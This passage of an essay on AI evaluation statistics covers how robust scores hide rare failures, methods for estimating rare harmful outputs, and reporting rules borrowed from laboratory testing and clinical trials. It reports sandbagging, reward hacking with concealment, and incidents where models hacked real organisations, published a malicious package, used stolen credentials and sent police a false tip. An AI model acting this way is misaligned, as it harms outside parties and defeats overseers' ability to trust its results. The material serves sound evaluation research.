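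A score below chance is strong evidence of sandbagging, but sandbagging models may not score that low. In *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models prompted to underperform favoured certain answer positions rather than avoiding the right answers. A model that always picks the same letter will score close to chance if the right answers are evenly spread across the letters, so a score at chance does not rule out sandbagging.

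## Rare failures and single dangerous successes

A capability score describes what a model usually does. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), a safety evaluation should measure how often a model causes harm and how bad the harm is. The score estimates the centre of a distribution, but judging safety requires information about its tail.

A model with a higher pass rate can still cost its users more. Suppose one model fails 2% of easy tasks and each failure costs the user $10, while another fails only 0.1% of them but each failure costs $10,000. Over a million tasks, the first model's 20,000 failures cost $200,000, and the second model's 1,000 failures cost $10 million.

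### What a clean test leaves open

If a failure happens once in 1,000 runs, the chance that a test of 1,000 independent runs shows none is

$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If a model fails once in every 1,000 uses, a test of 1,000 items has a 37% chance of showing exactly one failure. An outlier share of ε = 0.02 allows for 20 outliers in 1,000 results, so a single failure can easily be treated as one of them. If the model had a 99.9% chance of passing the item, the failure keeps only 9% of its influence on the capability estimate. Yet over a million uses that resemble the test, the same failure will happen about 1,000 times.

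When a test shows no failures, the *rule of three* gives an upper limit on the failure rate. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is close to e<sup>−np</sup>. This drops to 5% when np is about 3, so an evaluator can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below 3/n.

| Independent runs without a failure | Upper limit on the failure rate | Failures in a million uses at that rate |
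|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 |

Seeing one failure doesn't determine the rate precisely either. One failure in 1,000 runs is compatible with any rate between about 1 in 40,000 and 1 in 180.

The rule also assumes independent runs, but repeated attempts at the same item are not independent. Suppose an evaluator runs a model six times on each of 300 items, for 1,800 runs. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing the failure, the test will miss it about 17% of the time. But if 1 in 1,000 prompts always triggers the failure and the rest never do, the evaluator has only 300 chances to include such a prompt, and the test will miss the failure 74% of the time.

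A robust mixture model can't measure the rate of rare failures. With the outlier component's weight ε fixed at 0.02, the predicted chance of success never exceeds 99%, so the model predicts at least 10,000 failures in a million uses even for a flawless AI model. If the evaluator leaves out the outlier component when predicting, the predicted failure rate on very easy items is almost zero. The first figure comes from the evaluator's choice of ε and the second from the shape of the curve, so neither is a measurement.

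### Why nobody reports a 99% time horizon

METR points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the AI succeeds at least 98% of the time, especially where reliability is critical and mistakes are hard to spot. A 50% horizon gives little information about those tasks. But measuring a 99% horizon would require the roughly 300 varied tasks per band of task length mentioned earlier, which matches the first row of the table above. Without that variety, the suite might leave out the type of task the model fails at in real use.

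METR's other requirement, a suite with almost no faulty tasks, is harder to meet. A 99% success rate on 300 tasks allows only three failures, and three broken tasks would cause that many even for a flawless model. The audits described earlier found faults in 9% to 59% of items, which would mean at least 27 broken tasks out of 300.

Extrapolating from the middle of the curve does not solve this problem. Extending the two curves from METR's short-task experiment with Claude Opus 4.6 to 99% gives a horizon of about 20 seconds with the real results and nearly 4 minutes with the edited ones, a twelvefold difference.

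The choice of formula also matters at high success rates. In a reanalysis of METR's data, gushamilton (2026) fitted a logistic and a Weibull curve to the results of each of 14 language models. Each curve fit better for seven models, and the two gave nearly equal horizons at success rates from 20% to 80%. At 99.9%, the Weibull horizon was at least ten times shorter, and the gap widens further at higher success rates. gushamilton estimates that telling the two curves apart could take more than 10,000 tasks.

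METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend, because the 50% and 80% trends are so alike. That could well be true, but the trend only shows how fast a horizon grows, and someone deciding whether to leave a model unsupervised needs to know how long the horizon is now.

### One success on a very hard item

In a test of dangerous capabilities, a single unexpected pass may be the most important result. If a model succeeds at an attack to which the capability model assigned a 0.1% chance of success, a coin-flip mixture with ε = 0.02 gives that pass a weight of 0.09.

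In the earlier 20-item example, the model passed 15 ordinary items. If it then passes one item with a 0.1% chance of success and a discrimination of 1, the ordinary estimate of its ability rises from 1.10 to 1.39, and the mixture's estimate rises from 1.13 to 1.15. A reader could not tell from either number that the model had done something far beyond its usual level.

The pass may deserve more attention than that, depending on how else it could have happened. The table below assumes that, before the test, an evaluator gives the model a 5% chance of having the ability. On the open-ended task, a model with the ability succeeds in one run in ten, and the grader wrongly passes one failed run in 200. A reviewer who reads the transcript catches nine in ten of those false passes.

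| Evidence | Chance of seeing it with the ability | Chance of seeing it without | Chance that the model has the ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right answer to a four-option question | 100% | 25% | 17% |
| One pass on an open-ended task | 10.5% | 0.5% | 52% |
| The same pass, confirmed by a reviewer | 10% | 0.05% | 91% |

A right answer to a four-option multiple-choice question is weak evidence of capability, since a model that knows nothing gets one in four right by guessing. A model doesn't write a working exploit by luck, so when it succeeds on an open-ended task, the main alternative to real capability is a bad grader or a shortcut like those GPT-5.6 Sol took. Reading one transcript raises the probability that the success reflects real capability from about 50% to 91%. The mixture's weight can't reflect this evidence because it is calculated without the transcript.

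More attempts also produce more false passes. If a model with no ability makes 1,000 attempts, the grader in this example will wrongly pass about five. An unchecked pass in a large suite is therefore weak evidence, and it is reasonable to discount it in the score until someone has reviewed it. Once a reviewer confirms the pass, it should not be discounted in a judgement about danger, because it shows that the model can do the task.

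A confirmed pass doesn't show how often the model can repeat it. Even a capability that works once in 1,000 attempts can be useful in a software attack, because the attacker can see whether the exploit worked. At that rate, 1,000 attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success, and 3,000 give 95%. Some evaluators might reasonably object that such a capability is useless in practice, but I think that holds only when the attacker can't tell success from failure, as with a long laboratory procedure where one wrong step ruins the product.

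### Estimating rare behaviour directly

An evaluator can measure how close a model comes to a rare failure without waiting for one to occur. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) starts from the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that one response to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query that has produced only refusals may still have an elicitation probability of one in a million. The method tracks how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of queries.

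Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that its logarithm roughly follows a power law:

$$-\log Q(n) = C\,n^{-k}$$

They estimate C and k from the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the evaluation and extend the line to larger n. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries halves the number of zeros.

| Number of queries, n | Elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds |
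|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10 |

An evaluator who sampled one response to each of 1,000 queries would almost certainly see no failure. But the first two rows would be enough to forecast that the worst of 100,000 queries produces a failure about one time in ten.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used a sample of 900 queries to forecast the worst query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all their settings, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method. The simpler method fitted a bell curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones, which involves the same mistake of inferring the tail from the centre.

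Most of these tests used the probability of one fixed sentence or keyword, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. The forecasts depend on only ten queries, so they vary with the sample. They also cover deployments at most 1,000 times larger than the evaluation, and they assume that users will send the same kinds of queries as the evaluators did, which would not hold for an attacker who adapts.

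#### Sampling from a less safe copy

Measuring a small elicitation probability by brute force takes thousands of responses to one query. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the number with *importance sampling*. They alter the model's internal activations to make harmful responses more common, sample from the altered version, and correct for the alteration:

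$$\hat p = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\,h(x_i)$$

Here p(x) is the chance that the original model writes response x, q(x) is the chance that the altered model does, and h(x) is 1 if a judge model rates the response harmful and 0 otherwise. Suppose 250 of 500 responses are harmful and each was 5,000 times more likely under the altered model. The estimate is then one half divided by 5,000, or 1 in 10,000. Angell and colleagues matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

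Their brute-force results also show how little a single response reveals. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests. For both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, the most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. Over 10,000 samples per request, Llama gave at least one harmful response to 74% of the requests and Qwen to 64%. Rewording mattered even more. A harmless-looking paraphrase of one request about spreading xenophobia raised Phi-4's estimated chance of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%.

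Even rare mistakes by the judge matter at this scale. If it wrongly rated one safe response in 10,000 as harmful, 63% of requests that drew only safe responses would still show at least one "harmful" response in 10,000 samples. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, so the 74% depends on an error rate that would hardly matter in an ordinary benchmark. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and they tested it only on single exchanges with models that don't reason before answering.

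#### Methods that need less access

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model, rather than from an altered copy. It regularly shifts effort towards half-written responses that look more likely to end in the rare event, and it requires no extra training.

The method in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) needs only the model's responses, so it works on commercial models. It breaks one small probability into several larger ones. If 10% of prompts produce a long response, 10% of those produce a very long one, and 20% of those produce an extreme one, the chance of an extreme response is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.2%. At each stage, the method makes small changes to the prompts that produced the longest responses.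 According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), this kind of sampling is hard to apply directly to language models because text is discrete. Eshra and colleagues avoid this problem by varying a list of continuous numbers and converting it into a prompt.

Eshra and colleagues estimated the chance of excessively long responses from models including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in some cases with as few as 200 evaluations. The estimates varied a lot with how the method generated prompts, and the researchers warn against reading them as rates in real use. The method also relies on the behaviour getting worse by degrees, as response length does, but a model may tamper with a grader without any earlier warning signs.

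### Incidents in Anthropic's evaluations

In July, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 cybersecurity evaluation runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), models broke into real organisations' systems in six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. The runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated machine and retrieve hidden data. The prompts stated that the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

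In one of the six runs, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used stolen credentials to get further into that company's infrastructure.

The usual score for such an exercise records whether the model found the flag. A run that harmed an outside company could therefore enter the response matrix as an ordinary pass or fail, and no estimator, robust or not, would show anything unusual.

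In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment with a fourth incident that the first search had missed. Anthropic concluded that the models had disregarded evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. Its testing before release had not indicated misalignment this severe. Anthropic then rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and the model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models.

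The UK AI Security Institute tested Mythos 5 with internet access deliberately switched on. In nine of the 43 runs, the model acted outside the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

| Setting | How often models took harmful or unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's widest search, covering many kinds of run | 7 runs in about 481 million |
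| Cybersecurity runs in the July review | 6 in 141,006 |
| UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos 5 | 9 in 43 |
| Simulated replication with Mythos 5 | about 80% |

The rows cover different models and somewhat different behaviour, so they are not four estimates of one rate. Still, most of the gap between the first row and the last probably reflects how rarely a model was in that situation. An average over all runs depends more on which situations the evaluators happened to create than on what the model does in a dangerous one. Anthropic considers the behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody is telling Claude to carry out a cyberattack, and is cautious about how far the simulated results apply to the real world.

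An isolated run can also matter even when it does little damage. In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described models submitting sensitive forms and working around access restrictions on real websites. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing example tasks and performing them on randomly chosen webpages, and in one run it sent police a made-up tip about an unsolved killing. Its instructions prohibited logging in and making purchases, but not submitting forms. The police system marked the tip as spam. Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring catches such behaviour.

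### When a robust score hides a real failure

A robust score is most likely to hide a failure that is rarer than the outlier share. A much more common failure, such as one that occurs in 10% of the results in the 1,000-item example, will affect the score, even if readers can't tell the cause from it.

The failure also has to have a cause other than lack of ability. Failures from lack of ability fall mostly on hard items, where the mixture barely discounts them. But a particular phrase, or a mistaken belief that its surroundings are simulated, can make a model fail an item it would otherwise pass 999 times in 1,000, and the mixture removes most of that failure's weight.

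Discounting such a failure in the score does serious harm only if the failure is serious. A model that misplaces a comma once in 1,000 runs is still a good model, and a score that ignores the error is arguably more useful. But the failure would get the same weight of 0.09 if the model had deleted a customer's database, because the likelihood has no term for how much harm a failure does.

Finally, leaving a failure out of the capability score hides it only if no other report, such as an incident report, describes it. But other people can't be relied on to notice the failure. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not detected the break-ins. The fourth incident took place in January, and Anthropic found it in August.

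## Reporting a robust score without losing the failures

A capability score is not meant to record every incident. Epoch AI compares its index to an IQ test, which captures a broad ability rather than performance on specific skills. On this view, a robust score that is unaffected by a deleted database is working as intended, and the deletion stays hidden only if nothing else in the evaluator's report mentions it. METR already separates incidents from capability scores. It described GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating and concealment in words, next to the model's time horizons, and its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* has a separate guide to analysing a developer's internal incidents.

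The ordinary score isn't a good warning of failures either, because a reader who sees it fall can't tell whether the model destroyed a file, the grader crashed, or the model is weaker.

But this defence assumes that people read the rest of the report, and often they see only one number, such as a point on a graph, which can't describe an incident. Transformer describes METR's graph of time horizons as "Exhibit A" for the exponential growth of AI capabilities over several rounds of model releases.

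Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) makes a broader case against relying on averages. The Princeton team tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs. Accuracy rose steadily between early 2024 and late 2025, but reliability, which they measured by consistency, robustness and predictability, improved only slightly. They want evaluators to report the worst outcomes and the spread of severity as well as accuracy, because accuracy counts a badly formatted answer and a deleted production database as one failure each. Their objection applies to both ordinary and robust scores, so it is a reason not to publish either on its own.

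### Choosing the rule after seeing the results

A robust score also gives the person calculating it more choices. In the example with 20 ordinary items and one failed easy one, the estimate ranges from 0.62 under the ordinary fit to 1.47 with an outlier share of 0.2. A developer that tried several rules and published its favourite could claim an expected pass rate on the ordinary items of anywhere from 65% to 81%. A company selling a model would probably prefer the high figure, while one that wants to stay below a danger threshold might prefer a mixture that discounts a surprising success.

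An honest evaluator can introduce the same bias. In November 2025, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and reviewed many failed runs by an earlier version of the model. It identified seven problematic tasks, and leaving them out raised the 50% horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR called this procedure "highly biased" because it had investigated only failures. Suppose a test of 100 tasks wrongly scores five as failures and five as successes. The errors cancel, but an evaluator who checks only the failures will correct the first five and raise the score by five points.

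### Deviant laboratories and adverse events

Chemists have used robust averages for decades in a setting where hiding a bad result would defeat the purpose. In *proficiency testing*, an organiser sends the same sample to many laboratories and grades each one by how far its measurement lies from an assigned value, which is often a robust average of all the results. ISO (2015), in the international standard ISO 13528, gives the usual grade:

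$$z = \frac{x - x_{pt}}{\sigma_{pt}}$$

Here x is the laboratory's result, x<sub>pt</sub> is the assigned value and σ<sub>pt</sub> is a standard deviation chosen for the purpose. A |z| between 2 and 3 is a warning, and a |z| of 3 or more calls for action.

Suppose ten laboratories measure the lead in a water sample. Nine report 9.7, 9.8, 9.9, 9.9, 10.0, 10.0, 10.1, 10.2 and 10.3 micrograms per litre, and the tenth reports 15.0. The table shows the tenth laboratory's grade when the organiser calculates both the centre and the spread from these results.

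| Method | Centre | Spread | z of the tenth laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean and standard deviation | 10.49 | 1.59 | 2.8 |
| Median and scaled median deviation | 10.0 | 0.22 | 22 |

With the ordinary method, the bad result pulls the mean towards itself and inflates the spread, so it gets only a warning. With ten laboratories, no result can get a z-score above 2.85 by this method, however wrong it is. The robust method gives the bad result almost no weight in the average, so that result stands out.

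ISO also has the organiser first remove obvious blunders, such as results in the wrong units, and deal with them separately, for example by contacting the laboratory. If it is unclear whether a result is a blunder, it stays in. ISO generally prefers robust methods to deleting outliers, and an organiser who does delete one should still grade that laboratory by the same criteria as the others. ISO (2022) left these rules unchanged in a minor revision.

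AI evaluators can't simply copy this arrangement, because discounting an outlier usually improves the grade of the model that failed. In proficiency testing, the robust average describes the group of laboratories, and a laboratory whose result is discounted still gets a bad grade. A robust capability score instead describes the model that produced the discounted result. Proficiency testing avoids the problem because a large deviation also prompts an investigation, and robust capability scoring needs the same rule.

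Clinical trials handle this problem by reporting serious harms separately from the average result. A trial of a blood pressure drug reports the average fall in blood pressure, which one death among 1,000 patients would barely change. The 1995 international guideline on trial reports, E3, asks for individual listings of deaths and other serious adverse events, with a short narrative of each. An event counts as serious because of its outcome, such as death, a stay in hospital or lasting disability, whatever its effect on the average. When a company suspects that its drug caused a serious reaction that was also unexpected, a companion guideline, E2A, gives it 15 days to tell regulators, or seven if the reaction was fatal or life-threatening.

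If a clinical trial's protocol didn't specify how to treat outliers, the 1998 guideline E9 calls for one analysis with the actual values and at least one that removes or reduces the outliers' effect. The analysts should then discuss how the results differ.

A control group in a drug trial shows how many heart attacks would have happened without the drug. AI evaluations usually have no control group, and the nearest equivalents are reruns and the results of other models on the same item.

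### A reporting procedure

An evaluator could combine these practices in six steps.

1. Fix the rule before the first run. Write down the item response model, the outlier component, ε, the weight below which a result goes on a list for review, and a definition of serious behaviour.
2. Publish the ordinary and robust scores together, with an interval for each. A large gap between them tells readers that a few results matter a great deal.
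3. List every result whose weight falls below the stated level, passes as well as failures. With a coin-flip mixture, an ε of 0.02 and a level of 0.5, the list contains results to which the capability model gave a chance of less than about 1%.
4. Review each listed result and record its cause, using evidence such as transcripts and reruns. "No cause found" is an acceptable entry.
5. Correct or remove only items that the review has shown to be faulty, and do so for every model that took them. Then refit, and publish the scores from before and after.
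6. Report serious behaviour separately, whatever its weight.

In the first step, an evaluator can still use the data to choose the formula, by naming the candidates and the criterion in advance and then accepting the result. UK AISI's *HiBayES*, a statistical framework for evaluations, includes a formal comparison of candidate statistical models, which favoured a beta-binomial model on an agent benchmark.

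The list in the third step will miss some faults, such as a broken task whose repeated failures are each only mildly surprising. An evaluator can catch more of them by also listing items whose runs are improbable when taken together, and by reviewing a random sample of the unlisted results. If a sample of 60 contains no faults, the evaluator can be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the unlisted results are faulty. The sample should include passes to reduce the bias that METR described.

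### Five flagged results

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 items once each. It passes 75 of 100 ordinary items (a = 1, b = 0), 886 of 890 very easy ones (a = 2, b = −4) and one of ten very hard ones (a = 2, b = 6). The evaluator has fixed ε at 0.02 and the listing level at 0.5. Only the four failures on very easy items and the one pass on a very hard item fall below that level.

| Result | Weight | What the review finds | What happens to the result |
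|---|---|---|---|
| Failure on an arithmetic question | 0.003 | The answer key is wrong and the model was right | Correct the key for every model; the failure becomes a pass |
| Failure on a file conversion | 0.003 | The server crashed | Rerun; the model passes |
| Failure on a disk clean-up | 0.003 | The model deleted backups it had been told to keep | Keep the failure and report the behaviour |
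| Failure on a date calculation | 0.003 | No cause found; the model passes five reruns | Keep the failure |
| Pass on a very hard programming task | 0.006 | The model copied a solution left in the environment | Remove the solution and rerun; the model fails. Report the cheating |

Correcting the results changes the scores as follows.

| Estimate | Before the review | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
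| Ordinary | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| Robust | 1.13 | 1.13 |

The robust score doesn't change. It would have been 1.13 whether all four failures had been crashes or deleted backups, so a reader can learn nothing about the failures from it. It is still the better guide to how the model will do on ordinary items, because it implies a pass rate of about 76%, close to the 75% the model achieved, while the corrected ordinary score implies 71%. The remaining gap between the two scores comes almost entirely from the deleted backups and the unexplained failure.

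The evaluator also searches the other 995 transcripts for serious behaviour. In one, the model passed a very easy item by using a password it found in another user's folder. That pass kept 99% of its weight, so no listing level would have distinguished it from the other easy passes.

The published report would then give both pairs of scores, the five results and their causes, and descriptions of the deletion, the cheating and the stolen password. It should also give the number of runs in which each of these three serious behaviours could have happened. If only 40 of the tasks involved files worth deleting, the deletion rate on those tasks could be far higher than one in 1,000.

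### When a review is worth its cost

Reviewing five transcripts is easy, but an evaluation with a million runs could produce thousands of flagged results. A simple rule is to investigate when

$$p \times L > c$$

where p is the chance that the flagged result is a real failure, L is the loss from missing it and c is the cost of the review.

Suppose an agent that manages customer records fails an easy task. In past evaluations, one flagged result in 20 turned out to be a real failure. If this one is real and nobody notices, it will cost customers about $20,000 after release. An engineer can review the transcript in half an hour for $50. The expected loss, p × L, is 0.05 × $20,000, or $1,000, 20 times the cost of the review. The review would break even if only one flagged result in 400 were real.

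An evaluator can't estimate p from the weight, because a crash and a deletion can have the same weight. Records of earlier reviews are a better source, which is another reason to write down every cause. L is harder to estimate, since an evaluator often can't know how bad a failure was without reading the transcript. As a substitute, the evaluator can use the worst thing the model could plausibly have done in that run, which is far worse if the model had internet access than if it could only choose between four letters.

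The rule also assumes that a reviewer would recognise a real failure. If reviewers do so only half the time, the evaluator should halve the left-hand side. A bigger weakness is that the developer often pays for the review while other people bear most of the loss. A developer that counts only its own losses will review too little, so L has to include everyone's losses.

Automated screening lowers c. If a language model can screen a transcript for ten cents, screening is worthwhile whenever the expected loss exceeds ten cents. That justifies screening almost every run and saving human reviewers for the suspicious ones.

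### Current practice

METR's process already works this way. According to METR, a time horizon evaluation involves about 1,000 runs. METR uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag possible *reward hacks*, its term for runs in which the model cheats. Several human reviewers then examine the flagged runs and decide on any rescoring. In theory the runs should take about a day, but the whole process typically takes at least one to two weeks.

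METR flags suspicious behaviour, while the procedure above flags improbable results, so each can catch things the other misses. A search for reward hacks would probably find the copied solution and might find the stolen password, but a wrong answer key involves no suspicious behaviour to flag. Checking the results with low weights would find the wrong key but miss the password.

METR also publishes alternative scores, which show how much a result depends on the way reward hacks are counted. A single headline number would hide this. When METR counted GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's reward hacks as successes, the 50% horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. That was well within the original interval of 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes, so METR could reasonably conclude that how it counted the hacks didn't matter to its risk assessment. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same choice changed the horizon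 more than twentyfold.

Official guidance supports several of the steps but does not combine them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, gives the shared advice of nine countries and the European Union. The network considers summary statistics insufficient on their own. It tells evaluators to keep full logs, read transcripts (particularly those of failed runs and anomalous outputs), and sort failures into categories. It also recommends worst-case statistics for risk assessment and considers it best practice to approve the experiments and draft reports before starting work with the model. But the guidance has no rule for results that a robust estimator has discounted, and it does not cover how to interpret results. It also excludes AI agents, although it notes that many of the practices apply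 to them.

*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from the US standards institute NIST, invited comments in January on a draft guide that advises evaluators to consider publishing item-level results as well as totals. In February, NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* argued that evaluators should adopt an explicit statistical model and disclose its assumptions. The outlier share is one such assumption. NIST fitted its own statistical model to results from 22 language models on three benchmarks and noted that the estimates of question difficulty can help identify problematic questions. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* describes a joint paper with the UK AI Security Institute and other evaluators on how to build and validate tools that scan transcripts.

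Publishing every flagged result could do harm. A list from a biological weapons test might reveal dangerous information, and a list that quotes private test questions could leak them into the training data of later models. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), suggests different levels of detail for the public, for trusted bodies such as governments, and for developers. Evaluators could apply this to flagged results by publishing the number with each cause and a plain description of any serious behaviour, and giving the transcripts to a government institute.

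That access would also let outsiders check the reviewers' work. A developer that labels its own failures could record every awkward one as a server crash, and fixing ε in advance would not prevent this. An outside reviewer with the logs could look for evidence of each reported crash.
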